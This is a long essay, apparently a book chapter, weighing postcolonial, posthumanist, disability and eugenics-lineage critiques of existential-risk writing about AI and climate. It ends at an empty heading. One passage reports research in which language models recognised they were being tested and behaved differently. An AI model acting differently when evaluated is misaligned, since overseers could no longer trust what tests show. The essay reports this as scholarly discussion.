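Scholars were arguing over the universal "we" in writing about climate change years before critics raised the question about AI. In 2009 the historian Dipesh Chakrabarty defended thinking at the level of the species, although he was known for criticizing Europeans who treated their own history as the model for everyone's. In his essay, published in Eurozine as *The climate of history*, he says that historians since the Enlightenment have written about the human past mainly as a story of freedom. They did not notice that people were also becoming a geological force as they won that freedom. Whatever rights people celebrate, he argues, they must not upset the physical conditions on which human life depends.

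According to the summary of the Polish edition, *Klimat historii. Cztery tezy*, Chakrabarty thinks a species history of humans should supplement global histories of capital rather than replace them. In *Climate and Capital*, Chakrabarty (2014) likewise says that the story of "our necessarily divided human lives" needs to be supplemented by a story about collective life as a dominant species. He calls the gap between the two stories a rift and expects anyone who writes about the climate to keep moving between them.

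The human ecologists Andreas Malm and Alf Hornborg replied in 2014 that a species cannot have caused something a small part of it did. British mill owners chose coal-fired steam power, and neither their workers nor the people of the colonies had a say. Rich countries later emitted most of the carbon. Malm and Hornborg also rejected Chakrabarty's remark that the rich have no lifeboats in the climate crisis, since floods and storms already affect rich and poor very differently.

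Malm and Hornborg, like Wynter, are right that most people did little to cause global warming. Chakrabarty is also right about the physical limits, which do not depend on who crosses them. A more equal world that burned the same amount of coal would warm just as much, so we cannot work out from the history of capitalism alone how much coal people can safely burn.

They disagree most directly about whether the rich will have lifeboats, and the answer depends on the disaster. *The Apocalypse from Below* (Davidson 2024) mentions Silicon Valley billionaires who say the way to survive the century's cataclysms, including misaligned AI, is to build fortified bunkers or colonies in space. Money may well protect people from a flood or a food shortage, but it would not protect them from the kind of superintelligence that Yudkowsky and Soares describe, which could easily breach a bunker. If Yudkowsky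 and Soares are right about the danger, Chakrabarty's remark that there are no lifeboats for the rich is truer of AI than of the climate.

### White futures

In *Worlding beyond ‘the’ ‘end’ of ‘the world’*, Audra Mitchell and Aadita Chaudhury (2020) examine popular writing on human extinction, global catastrophic risks and "eco-apocalypse", and ask whose world the writers expect to end. These writers are scientists, political scientists and journalists who tell a wide public what the gravest threats are and how to protect the future of "humanity". Existential-risk writing for general readers overlaps with this genre.

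Mitchell and Chaudhury call some stories about the end of the world "white apocalyptic visions." They argue that the assumptions in these stories reveal a motive of "securing white futures" rather than a general concern with the future. Davidson draws on their work to make a milder claim, that when people in the Global North speak of the end of the world, they often express the particular fears of prosperous populations and sideline environmentalists from the Global South. This claim is easier to defend because a critic can check whose fears and whose remedies a book discusses without knowing why its author wrote it.

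Mitchell and Chaudhury contrast these visions with the futures imagined by Black and Indigenous people and other people of colour, including Afrofuturism, Indigenous futurism and the South Asian tradition of desi-futurism. In *After the end of the world?*, Chipato and Chandler (2023) give the musicians Sun Ra, Alice Coltrane and George Clinton as examples of Afrofuturism, and quote the scholar Kara Keeling, who finds in it a yearning for another planet that runs on "the space-time of Black liberation". Such works do not rebut estimates of how likely extinction is, but they bear on what people hope to save. A reader of disaster books could easily conclude that the only choices are ruin and more of the present, and these works offer others.

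Ardana (2025), in *Whose Apocalypse?*, makes a related argument using fiction. Cormac McCarthy's novel *The Road* is set in an ash-covered America with no place names. In the *Fallout* video games, the player leaves an underground shelter for a ruined country, kills raiders and mutants, and builds settlements. Ardana reads both as colonial fantasies in which the disaster has already emptied the land, so nobody has to feel guilty about taking it. This "apocalypse-as-genre" differs from "apocalypse-as-structure", the slow harm that people in Sumatra, Kalimantan and Papua already live with as oil palm plantations replace forests and peatlands burn.

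The reading fits *Fallout* well, since a player can hardly finish the game without salvaging and settling. It fits philosophers such as Bostrom and Ord less well, because they treat a ruined Earth as a loss and don't present starting again on it as a pleasure.

### Peoples who have already lived through it

Kyle Whyte, a Potawatomi philosopher whose work Davidson cites, objects to placing the catastrophe in the future. He says that Indigenous peoples have already endured the hardships under colonialism that others now dread from climate change, such as ecosystem collapse, forced relocation and cultural breakdown. He thinks his ancestors would have recognized the present as a dystopia.

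The Indigenous political theorist Nick Estes says that "Indigenous people are post-apocalyptic", and the novelist N. K. Jemisin describes Black history as "the apocalypse again and again and again". According to Chipato and Chandler, the anthropologist Zoe Todd objects that presenting environmental crisis as a new, world-ending threat overlooks the many worlds that modernity has already ended, including those of Indigenous peoples and enslaved Africans. In *The End of the World, for Whom?*, a climate justice activist writes that people from already broken worlds never had "full access" to the world that others fear losing.

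Whyte's claim rests on history that nobody seriously disputes, so it is stronger than an inference about disaster writers' motives. If it is true, a writer who calls the collapse of a society unprecedented is mistaken. It also gives people whose communities survived such a collapse some standing as experts on it, and a reason to be wary when the heirs of those who caused it offer to protect everyone from the next one.

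### Existential risk as "White Crisis"

Syed Mustafa Ali, a lecturer in computing at the Open University in Britain, applies this line of thought to AI. In Ali (2019), *“White Crisis” and/as “Existential Risk”*, he criticises the ideas that the religion scholar Robert Geraci named "Apocalyptic AI". Geraci used the name for popular books in which researchers promise that intelligent machines will bring a paradise and that people will later have to move their minds into machines. He traced these promises to Jewish and Christian beliefs about the end of days. Ali asks who is included in the "our" when Geraci writes that the promises reflect "our traditionally religious concerns".

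Ali's argument depends on an unusual definition of "the world" as the global order that grew out of Columbus's voyages, with the West at the centre and everyone else at the edge. In his view, this order outlasted the formal end of empire. A "White Crisis" is a time when non-white people challenge white dominance of that order and white people grow anxious about losing it. Ali's examples run from Lothrop Stoddard's *The Rising Tide of Color* (1920) to Douglas Murray's *The Strange Death of Europe* (2017), and he sees the election of Donald Trump and the Brexit vote as responses to the latest crisis.

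Ali then proposes that readers take "the end of the world" in writing about AI to mean the end of this world, whatever the writers say they mean. On his account, the hope of a posthuman future is part of the same anxiety. Europeans once ranked themselves as human and others as subhuman. Now that those others have successfully claimed to be human, transhumanists preserve the ranking by adding a higher rank, the enhanced or posthuman, which white Westerners can expect to reach first. He calls this repeated adjustment "algorithmic racism", using the algorithm as a metaphor for a procedure that runs again on new material.

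He hedges the argument heavily. He describes existential-risk talk as a strategy for keeping white dominance, but one that is "perhaps merely rhetorical". He argues that racial anxiety contributes to transhumanism and gives it urgency, but is not its only cause. He also suggests that the real threat may be the gradual spread of "smart" devices that augment some people's intelligence, rather than a machine that ends the world.

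Ali (2024), in *AI and/as Racialised Political Theology*, hedges less than in the earlier article, which was about how people talk about AI. He now says that "we should be thinking about AI as white supremacy". Political theologians study how ideas about God carry over into ideas about political power. Ali starts from the German jurist Carl Schmitt, a member of the Nazi party, who held that the main concepts of the modern state are religious concepts in secular form, and that the sovereign is whoever can suspend the law. Ali calls this place above the law the "God-spot". He argues that Europeans turned a religious ranking of beings into a racial ranking of the planet's peoples, following a template set by the Crusades, and that whiteness is now trying to occupy the God-spot by becoming AI.

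Ali's own examples weaken the larger claim. He illustrates power above the law with the failure of United Nations talks to ban lethal autonomous weapons, which he blames on the United States and China. China is clearly a sovereign in Schmitt's sense, but its government is hard to see as an instance of whiteness. Ali also mentions a rival theory from Neda Atanasoski and Kalindi Vora, in which white people keep the rank of human while machines take the subhuman place once given to others. The two theories put AI at opposite ends of the ranking, and Ali names no observation that would show which is correct.

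He recommends the Butlerian Jihad, the war against thinking machines in the backstory of Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels, as a guide for responding to AI. This conclusion is closer to the views of some existential-risk writers than one might expect.

### What would count as evidence of motive

Ali makes several claims about motive and does not always separate them. When he says that the move from human to transhuman is "intended" to preserve a hierarchy, he is making a claim about what people want. Letters, drafts or interviews in which people connect their fears about AI with the standing of white people would support that claim, but he cites none.

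He relies instead on who the people are and where their ideas come from. He describes the Apocalyptic AI community as dominated by white Western men, and cites a 2017 *Wired* article on "Earth's Guardians" that carried a photograph of six white Europeans. He also traces present-day talk of an information age back through Columbus, who hoped to free Jerusalem, to Joachim of Fiore, a twelfth-century abbot who divided history into three ages and some of whose beliefs Columbus shared. The photograph is fair evidence of whom the magazine pictured as saviours. But a group can be mostly white for many reasons, and people can repeat an old story without sharing the aims of those who first told it.

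Researchers could test the weaker claim, that racial anxiety adds to the fear of AI. If Ali is right, people who worry about white decline should fear extinction from AI more than otherwise similar people do. Warnings should also rise and fall more closely with racial politics than with progress in AI. The mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" in 1965, during the American civil rights struggle, which fits Ali's theory, but computers were also improving quickly then, which fits the ordinary explanation. The wave of public statements since 2023 followed striking advances in AI capabilities.

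Comparisons between countries would also help test Ali's theory. If people in India or Nigeria who hear the case for AI risk find it as worrying as people in Britain do, white anxiety is not needed to explain the worry. Another test is what those who warn of extinction are willing to give up. The theory would gain support if they lost interest whenever Western companies were safely ahead, and Amodei's argument that authoritarian states must not build AI first supports it slightly. A call to ban superintelligence everywhere fits the theory badly, because the ban would stop the project through which, according to Ali, white dominance is supposed to continue.

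*Earth beyond repair* makes a similar claim about American disaster films. It compares three of their common themes, the great flood, nuclear war and the "population bomb", with geologists' proposals for when humans began to reshape the Earth, and concludes that the stories reveal fears of "racialized others taking over the planet". The evidence is most direct for the population bomb, because the threat in those films is other people. In a story about AI the threat is a machine, so the critic has to supply the racial meaning.

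Critics could set aside authors' motives and ask what effects existential-risk talk has, for instance whether it moves money and authority towards people who already have them. Even a well-intentioned author could contribute to that effect. Critics would need evidence about institutions to show this, but they would not have to guess what an author secretly fears.

### The end of a world and the end of the species

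Much of this argument depends on two meanings of "the end of the world". The phrase can mean that a people loses its way of life, including the land, language, institutions and relationships that made it a people, or that every human being dies, and claims that are true in the first sense are often false in the second.

| Claim | End of a world | End of the species |
|---|---|---|
| It has happened before | Yes, to many peoples | No |
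| Some of those affected can survive it | Usually | No |
| People with little share in that world lose less | Often | No, they die too |
| It could set some people free | Possibly | No |
| Survivors can teach others about it | Yes | There are none |

Whyte's and Estes's claims belong in the middle column, because Indigenous people today can say that the apocalypse has already happened, whereas nobody would be left to say it after an extinction. This difference doesn't weaken what Whyte and Estes say about collapse, relocation and colonial rule, but it does mean that Indigenous peoples' history gives no reason to be calmer about a danger that would kill their descendants as well.

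Davidson draws the line less sharply. He defines an apocalypse as a catastrophe, or a series of them, that destroys the familiar institutions and practices of the present. Following the philosopher Jacob Taubes, he adds that once a movement talks to other movements, what it took for the end of the cosmos turns out to be the end of *a* cosmos. Davidson says that even the philosopher Günther Anders, who warned that nuclear war would extinguish humanity, spoke from a particular position and referred to the end of a particular world.

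People can refer to more than their own situation, even though everyone, including Anders, speaks from a particular position. A resident of one district can warn that an earthquake will flatten the whole city. Ali's proposal has the same problem. A writer who fears that AI will kill everyone on Earth, including those whom the colonial order ranks lowest, is not describing the end of that order under another name.

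A people and its society can also be destroyed together. After 1492, disease, war and enslavement killed most of the people in the Americas and destroyed their societies. Existential-risk writers don't fully separate the two losses either, because their definition covers unrecoverable collapse and permanent dystopia as well as extinction. Someone has to decide which features of a civilization must return before it counts as having recovered. Bostrom's miserable remnant counts as a catastrophe under this definition. American officials in the nineteenth century also described Indigenous nations as remnants, but those nations had their own view of whether their lives were worth continuing.

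Mitchell and Chaudhury's question about whose world is ending seriously challenges the parts of the definition of existential risk that concern collapse and lost potential, because a writer can fear the loss of industry, laboratories and universities and call it the loss of humanity's future. The question does little to challenge the claim that everyone might die. Critics should first check which claim an author is making, and many authors make both.

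### Apocalyptic politics from below

Some who accept that colonized peoples have already lost worlds still want to speak of the end of the world. Davidson's article in the *American Political Science Review* defends doing so in certain circumstances. He begins with two objections. Mid-century liberals thought that belief in a paradise after the destruction helped totalitarian rulers excuse mass killing. Environmental thinkers worry that fear of collapse leaves people feeling doomed, or ready to accept surveillance and military intervention. In both cases, people come to believe that history has one path and stop debating alternatives.

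Davidson borrows his answer from just war theory, in which a war needs a good cause, proper conduct and an acceptable aim. He thinks other defenders of apocalyptic politics have considered conduct but neglected cause, by which he means the social position of those who invoke the end. Ordinary politics offers little hope to people whose oppression is built into ordinary institutions, but imagining the end of the present order can make their situation clearer to them and suggest that another order is possible. He calls this the apocalypse "from below".

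One of his examples is "The Comet", a 1920 short story by W. E. B. Du Bois. A comet strikes New York, and Jim, a Black man who survives, can eat in a hotel that would have turned him away the day before. He also begins to fall in love with a white woman. The story depends on the world of segregated New York ending and on people surviving to enjoy life without it.

An apocalypse "from above" has the opposite effect, according to Davidson. Powerful people already have choices, and talk of unavoidable catastrophe hides them. Spanish colonists and Nazi leaders presented their violence as something history required. He puts billionaires with their bunkers and space colonies in the same category, because they present escape as the only option when they could spend the money on something else.

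Parts of the AI industry fit this description. The head of an AI company who warns of extinction but also says that someone will build the technology anyway is describing his own decision as fate. Those who call for a ban, by contrast, insist that governments and companies can still choose. Both may be well-connected people in rich countries, so social position alone does not distinguish them.

Davidson's test also does not show whether a warning is true. He says that dominant groups can deal with their problems without apocalyptic politics, but if a technology really could kill everyone, the problem is hard to describe without saying so. The conduct-based defence he discusses suits such warnings better. The political theorist Alison McQueen approves of imagining the end to prevent it, provided the speaker leaves open what people should do. The one-sentence 2023 statement on extinction risk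 comes close to meeting her condition, since it says that reducing the risk should be a priority but proposes no policy.

Farai Chipato and David Chandler agree with the critics that the universal "we" of climate writing presents humanity as both a threatened victim and an unwitting culprit, and that this hides colonial violence. But they are skeptical when scholars go on to look to Black and Indigenous ways of life for a better future. They discuss work like Mitchell and Chaudhury's under the heading of "decolonial affirmation" and think it risks leaving the present order in place.

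Chipato and Chandler reason that people developed the admired skills of improvising and adapting under conditions they did not choose. If the catastrophe has already happened and the task is to live creatively among the ruins, nobody needs to remove what caused it. Chipato and Chandler compare this with Marx, who wanted to abolish the conditions that produced working-class life, and so did not romanticize it or base a plan for the future on it. They also draw on Nelson Maldonado-Torres, who objected that his fellow philosopher Enrique Dussel confused being excluded by modern society with standing outside it. Suffering under the system does not in itself give a poor or colonized person the knowledge that will replace it.

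Instead of hopeful futures, Chipato and Chandler propose what they call the Black Horizon, a refusal to imagine another world until people have taken apart the antiblack one they live in. Their warning against turning survivors into teachers for everyone else is a good one, and it applies to anyone who would bring "Indigenous wisdom" into AI policy as a source of resilience. The refusal is harder to accept, because people decide which institutions to take apart partly by comparing them with something better, and that is difficult when a movement will not say what it wants. Chipato and Chandler themselves praise Sun Ra, whose music they read as rejecting the human as modern society defines it, for "holding out for something beyond the abyss".

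## Intelligence as the test of who counts as human

Posthumanists share Wynter's suspicion of "the human", but they focus on the role of reason in its definition. European philosophers have usually said that people matter because they can reason. Posthumanists argue that if this is why humanity is worth saving, then anyone whom others judge to reason badly has a weaker claim to be saved, and other living things have almost none. Writing on AI risk may be open to this criticism, because Bostrom defines existential risk as a threat to "Earth-originating intelligent life".

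### The rational subject

The philosopher Rosi Braidotti opens her 2013 book *The Posthuman* by remarking that not everyone can say with certainty that they have always been human. She illustrates the problem with Leonardo da Vinci's Vitruvian Man, the well-proportioned male figure inside a circle and a square. She argues that humanists presented this figure as the measure of the species, although few people met the ideal. Women, colonized peoples and animals then appeared to lack some of his reason or self-command. This is close to what Wynter calls overrepresentation, but Braidotti includes other species among those left out. She wants an ethics that starts from the ties between people, other animals and the Earth.

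N. Katherine Hayles, a literary scholar, explains in *How We Became Posthuman* (1999) how the rational subject entered computer science. At the Macy conferences of the 1940s and 1950s, the founders of cybernetics came to treat information as a pattern that stays the same whatever carries it. If a mind is also a pattern, the body is only one possible container. Hayles discusses an operation imagined by the roboticist Hans Moravec, in which a robot surgeon copies a person's brain into a computer layer by layer and leaves the body to die. She thinks the person Moravec imagines saving is the liberal individual, who was supposed to have a body rather than be one. She says liberals could call that individual universal only by ignoring bodily differences such as sex and race.

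Other scholars find the same figure in AI itself. Halpin (2025), in *Artificial intelligence versus collective intelligence*, argues that the field automates one conception of intelligence, based on the autonomous individual of Locke and Kant. His main example is Herbert Simon, a founder of AI who connected his research to a wider programme in economics and politics. Wang and Baker, in *AI, digitalization, and the emergence of man3*, treat "intelligence" as the latest marker of Wynter's Man, after moral capacity and biological type.

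In writing on AI risk, "intelligence" is a measure of how dangerous a machine is and sometimes also a reason for valuing a being. The posthumanist objection applies only to the second use. Joshua Schuster, co-author of *Calamity Theory*, complains in *Transhumanism and Existential Risk with Josh Schuster and Derek Woods*, an episode of the podcast The Good Robot, that Bostrom's idea of intelligence is thin and leaves out its emotional, artistic and social kinds. This does little to weaken the warning about danger, because a machine that could plan better than any person would be dangerous even if it had no feeling for art, and great social skill would make it more dangerous still. But Schuster is right that an ability to reach goals is a poor reason to value whoever has it.

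Bostrom also thinks that intelligence is not enough to make a being valuable. His "orthogonality thesis" holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so a brilliant machine might have no goal beyond making paperclips. The usual argument for AI risk depends on this idea, and it would make little sense if its proponents thought that intelligence alone made a being valuable. Bostrom's definition of existential risk makes intelligent life the kind that matters, but he also needs some account of what that life should do. Posthumanists have a better case against him if they argue that he treats intelligence as necessary for a valuable future, rather than sufficient.

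### Disability and the worth of a life

Claire Colebrook, an Australian cultural theorist, connects extinction with disability in her 2018 essay "Lives Worth Living". She argues that people who imagine the end of humanity tend to mourn the life of a person who reasons, plans and chooses. The same idea of a person underlies judgments that some disabled lives are not worth living. A writer who explains what makes humanity worth saving may therefore unintentionally set a standard that some living people do not meet.

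Finneron-Burns's case of a virus that takes away everyone's ability to reason shows how easily this can happen. Many readers will agree that humanity has ended in that story. Yet some people alive now have never had complex language or abstract thought, and their families do not regard them as something other than human. The troubling inference has three steps:

1. Humanity is valuable because human beings can reason.
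2. Some human beings reason much less than others, and a few hardly at all.
3. Those human beings therefore matter less.

A defender of Bostrom or Ord can accept the first two steps and reject the third, because what makes a population valuable need not be what gives each member a claim to protection. A nation's music can make it worth preserving, for example, without making citizens who cannot sing worth less. Each person's claim might rest on the capacity to suffer or, as the philosopher Eva Feder Kittay argues, on relationships. Kittay, whose daughter has severe cognitive disabilities, denies that anyone has to pass a test of reason to be a full member of the moral community.

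This reply doesn't rule out Colebrook's worry as a claim about influence. People who constantly hear that reason is what makes humanity precious may start to judge individuals by that standard, even if the logic doesn't justify it. *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs and values* (Tse et al., 2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Caviola and colleagues that bears on this. In the experiment, a sick human and a sick chimpanzee needed the same medicine, and there was enough for only one. The researchers varied the cognitive capacities of both. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, gave those capacities more weight than human respondents did, and favoured the chimpanzee when it had the higher capacity.

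The human answers suggest that most people do not rank lives mainly by cognition when one of the lives is human. They also give some support to Finneron-Burns's belief that people care about their own kind, for which she offered no survey. The models' answers are more worrying for disabled people, because a hospital could rely on such a model and it could rank some patients below an ape. But the dilemma was hypothetical, and the result does not show where the models acquired the preference.

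Disability also matters when writers describe the future they hope for. In Truthdig's *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?*, the philosopher Émile Torres lists disability among the perspectives missing from longtermist accounts of utopia. Most transhumanists expect technology to remove impairments, and many disabled people would welcome that. Some would not, including Deaf people who regard sign language as the basis of a culture. A future in which every child hears could be good, but calling it humanity's future treats as settled a question on which the people most affected disagree.

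### Other living things

Schuster also objects that Bostrom's definition doesn't mention animals or ecosystems. He finds it remarkable that so few existential-risk writers discuss the extinction of other species, the only kind anyone has been able to study. He draws on the Indigenous activist Winona LaDuke, who argues that wherever an animal disappears, some group of people is also being oppressed. He adds that people who want to align machines with human values might first notice how badly humans have aligned their values with those of animals.

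The comparison with how humans have treated other species helps the case for AI risk more than it harms it. Humans exterminated other species because they wanted the land and the animals could not stop them, not out of hatred. Yudkowsky and other writers on AI risk expect a superintelligent machine to treat people in much the same way.

Some longtermists do count animals. Torres quotes William MacAskill, a philosopher and leading longtermist, who thinks it plausible that wild animals' lives are on average worse than nothing. If so, MacAskill writes, the expansion of *Homo sapiens* has been good from the animals' own point of view, because fewer of them now live to suffer. He gives weight to every creature that can feel, so he does not value only reason. Braidotti would still object, because he includes animals as containers of pleasure and pain and decides on their behalf that most would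 be better off not existing. Including more beings in the "we" therefore does not settle who gets to judge their lives.

### The human in writing about superintelligence

*The Subject of Intelligence* (2024), a paper for the British International Studies Association's conference, combines the posthumanist and postcolonial objections. According to its abstract, existential-risk writers use "intelligence" both to turn AI into a nonhuman subject that threatens humanity and to explain why humanity deserves protection. The abstract describes intelligence as a category produced by colonial, gendered, racial and human-centred power relations. It adds that writers who see the growth of intelligence towards posthumanity as the highest moral value end up justifying forms of government that decide who may live and who may die.

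*Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?* (El Louadi and Ben Romdhane, 2025) illustrates the first half of this argument. It compares people with machines by their estimated cognitive capacity and lists IQ among its keywords. On such a scale, the machine is a greater version of what people already are. The word "obsolete" also suggests that humanity has a job to do. Both authors work at universities in Tunis, which makes it harder to attribute the fear of superior machines to white anxiety, as Ali did. Colonial history may still have shaped the measure, since colonized peoples can adopt a colonizer's standards, as Fanon observed.

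The second half, about who may live and who may die, needs much more support. Bostrom's 2002 paper treats the failure to reach posthumanity as a catastrophe, but that is quite different from a government letting people die for the sake of intelligence. A critic would have to show that officials or companies use the idea to decide whose lives to protect.

Imran, Lulla and Sappington (2025), in *The Subject of Emergent Misalignment in Superintelligence*, object instead that the human subject has gone missing. They mainly examine *AI 2027*, a scenario that a group of forecasters published in April 2025. In it, AI systems begin to automate AI research in early 2027, and superintelligence arrives by the end of that year. Imran and colleagues argue that the scenario presents the future as a choice between a fast path and a slow one, and leaves no room to ask who set the terms.

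A definition the critics quote from *AI 2027* partly supports their complaint that the human subject is absent. The forecast calls an AI system a "superhuman coder" if a company could use 5% of its computing budget to run thirty times as many copies of it as the company has human research engineers, with each copy working thirty times as fast as the best of them. The definition mentions people only as a measure of the system's scale and speed. But *AI 2027* also includes company executives, government officials and protesters, so the human subject is less absent than the complaint suggests. It focuses mostly on the people who make decisions and says little about the billions those decisions affect.

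Imran and colleagues also propose that AI systems are developing something like an unconscious. They cite research in which language models recognized that they were being evaluated and behaved differently, and compare this with the psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan's account of how people act when they know that someone is watching. The finding matters for anyone who tests AI systems, but training that rewards good behaviour under test conditions could explain it without an unconscious. They also compare AI systems with people who have the "Dark Triad" traits of narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. Colebrook's readers might notice that this uses a group of people with unusual minds as the model for an inhuman threat.

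One proposed remedy is to put "the human subject" back at the centre. Braidotti would ask which human that is, and why anyone belongs at the centre. Asking AI forecasters to say more about people is reasonable, but it doesn't change the universal "we".

### Which successors count

In The Good Robot episode, Schuster's co-author Derek Woods distinguishes transhumanists from posthumanists. He describes transhumanism as an extreme humanism that takes one human trait, usually rationality, and multiplies it. A footnote in Bostrom's 2002 paper supports this description, defining a posthuman civilization as a society of technologically enhanced beings with "much greater intellectual and physical capacities". Posthumanists, by contrast, think the trouble began when people separated reason from the body and from their relations with other living things.

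Bostrom and Ord both accept successors who are not human, Bostrom on the basis of descent and intelligence and Ord on the basis of moral agency. Their dispute with posthumanists, and with others in the technology industry, is therefore about which successors would make the loss of human beings acceptable, not about whether to value only the human species.

For some technologists, a machine needs little more than intelligence to count as humanity's heir. In *Life 3.0* (2017), Tegmark recalls a party at which Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, accused Elon Musk of prejudice against silicon-based life because Musk worried that machines might replace people. In a 2023 talk, the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that AI would inevitably succeed humanity and that people should plan for this without fear. Moravec had called intelligent machines "mind children" as early as 1988. On this view,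 people should feel about being replaced by machines roughly as parents feel about being outlived by their children.

The comparison with children leaves out several problems. Parents choose to have children, but most people have no say in whether a company builds their successors. Having children also rarely requires parents to die early. A machine could do everything intelligent people do without experiencing anything. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagined a civilization full of technological marvels with nobody to enjoy them, a "Disneyland without children". He regards that world as worthless, even though intelligence would have survived in it.

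| View | Successors it accepts | Where it is weakest |
|---|---|---|
| Sutton, Page | Machines more capable than people | Capability guarantees neither good aims nor experience |
| Bostrom's transhumanism | Enhanced people or digital minds whose world realizes enough of what is desirable | Someone must decide what is desirable |
| Finneron-Burns | None that lack human bodies | It gives no reason to someone who feels no attachment to human bodies |
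| Braidotti, Hayles | None ranked by intelligence; they value embodied life and its ties to other life | It gives little guidance on which machines to refuse |

Posthumanists have spent decades arguing that the line between human and machine is blurred, which makes it harder for them to object when someone proposes to cross it. Hayles can still object because she values mortality and dependence on a living world, and a mind in a data centre might have neither. But a machine could have a robot body, rely on a power grid and wear out, so her readers would have to say what sort of dependence matters.

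Anyone who thinks human rights rest on intelligence has a problem if machines become intelligent too. *From Slaves to Synths* (2026), an article on legal personality, points out that moral and legal orders built on the idea that only humans are intelligent would then need reinterpreting. If intelligence determines a being's rank, a sufficiently intelligent machine outranks every human, including those who used the ranking against others. People who fear replacement by AI therefore have their own reason to give up intelligence as the test, even if they don't accept any posthumanist theory.

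### The argument from eugenics

Some critics think existential-risk writers value intelligence because of where their movement came from. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her research on bias in AI systems, and Torres made the case in a 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday*. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from the research institute that Gebru founded, presents the paper as an explanation of how artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system at least as capable as people across most tasks) became a dominant goal. The argument runs roughly like this:

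1. From the late nineteenth century, eugenicists tried to improve the human stock by encouraging some people to have children and preventing others.
2. Julian Huxley, a British biologist and eugenicist, named and promoted transhumanism.
3. From the 1990s, genetic engineering seemed to make human improvement possible within a single generation, and a second wave of eugenicists took up the idea.
4. Transhumanism and the other movements in the bundle belong to that second wave, and they share members and hopes.
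5. People from these movements helped to make AGI a goal of the AI industry.
6. Eugenicists' old prejudices therefore persist in the effort to build AGI, while talk of "safety" and of benefiting humanity helps companies to escape responsibility.

The evidence for Huxley's part is good. Globaia, an educational website that sets out the paper's sources, notes that he was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. According to the magazine Seen & Unseen, he told a symposium in 1962 that "Our present civilization is becoming dysgenic", meaning that people with worse heredity were having more of the children, and he called for new techniques of human reproduction to reverse the trend. The magazine dates his first use of "transhumanism" to 1951, before he led the society, but he clearly saw the two commitments as connected.

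Step three depends on what counts as eugenics. California alone sterilized more than 20,000 people whom officials considered unfit. Today's advocates of enhancement want parents or patients to choose, and many think compulsion was the only thing wrong with the earlier movement. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of the paper, Gebru and Torres doubt that the second wave is free of the first wave's discriminatory attitudes. Disability scholars also answer that if most parents make the same choice under the same social pressure, fewer disabled people will be born, even though no official has ordered it.

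The overlap described in step four also exists for some people. Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, wrote to the Extropians' mailing list, and in 2005 founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, where several longtermists later worked. *Superintelligence* discusses selecting embryos for intelligence. This history shows that one influential author moved through several of the movements, but it is much weaker evidence about the thousands of people who now work on AI safety, many of whom came from computer science after 2020.

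Step six needs the most support. To establish it, Gebru and Torres would have to find prejudices in present-day projects and show that they came from this source rather than from the wider society. Discrimination in AI systems has other well-documented causes. Companies train models on records of human behaviour, including biased behaviour, and would do so without any influence from Huxley. *Disabling Intelligences*, a recent book on the eugenic legacy in AI, takes a more direct approach. According to Quinn (2026), it argues that existing AI systems work as engines of discrimination, a claim readers can test by examining what the systems do.

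### Bostrom on "dysgenic" pressures

Critics often cite a short entry in Bostrom's 2002 paper as proof of the lineage. He lists "dysgenic" pressures (the quotation marks are his) among the "crunches", the futures in which humanity survives but never becomes posthuman. Bostrom writes that advanced civilization may depend on having enough intellectually talented people, and that in some places people of greater intellectual achievement seem to have fewer children. If that went on long enough, he argues, humans might evolve into a "less brainy but more fertile species", which he names *homo philoprogenitus*, the lover of many offspring. He cites no source for the claim about fertility.

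He then gives three reasons to set the worry aside. First, IQ scores rose sharply over the twentieth century, although he adds that researchers had not settled whether this reflected real gains in important abilities. Second, parents may soon be able to choose genes associated with intelligence, health and long life. Third, natural selection works so slowly that other developments will make the matter irrelevant. He also considers crunches in general much less likely than sudden extinction.

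Bostrom's entry raises the old eugenic fear and concludes that it is not worth acting on. He does not mention race or propose to limit anyone's fertility. Huxley had called the same trend grave forty years earlier and demanded action. Quoting only Bostrom's first paragraph gives a false impression of the entry.

Still, Bostrom's entry supports the posthumanist objection better than it supports the charge of eugenic policy. The people in this future are alive and numerous, and he does not describe them as suffering. Their world would count as an existential catastrophe because they are not clever enough to build a posthuman one. He is also reassured partly by the possibility that parents will select for intelligence, which is exactly what Gebru and Torres mean by the second wave of eugenics. He assumes, without argument, that less intelligence would be a loss for humanity.

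### The 1996 email

In January 2023, a message that Bostrom had sent to the Extropians' mailing list in 1996 became public. In the message, which was about blunt speech, he wrote that Black people were less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur to illustrate how others would hear such a statement. Truthdig's *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics* reproduces a passage in which he said that he and many readers of the list would appreciate "unabashed objectivity" but that it might work less well with people outside the list.

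Bostrom apologized on his website when he learned that the email was about to circulate. He repudiated it, called the slur repulsive, and said the email did not represent his views, then or now. He called unequal access to education, nutrition and health care deeply unfair and a cause of differences in cognitive capacity. He left the question of whether genes also contribute to differences between groups to others with more relevant knowledge. He said he did not support eugenics as people commonly understand the term. Oxford investigated, and Bostrom later published its conclusion that he did not hold racist views and that his apology was sincere.

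Center for Genetics and Society's *The transhumanist philosopher, Silicon Valley money, and lab-made gametes* calls Bostrom's apology insufficient because he did not reject the racist pseudoscience about IQ that his email had endorsed. That criticism of the apology is fair. The article also claims that Bostrom consistently ranks the worth of individuals by cognitive ability. The 2002 entry does not support this, since it concerns what a civilization needs and does not discuss what any person is worth.

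The email is evidence of what Bostrom was willing to write at twenty-three and what he expected one audience to tolerate. It also supplies something Ali's theory lacked, private writing in which an author connects intelligence with race. But the email does not mention extinction or the future of humanity. To use it against the definition of existential risk, a critic would have to find the racial ranking in the definition or in how Bostrom applies it, and the definition refers to no group smaller than humankind.

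### What a lineage can show

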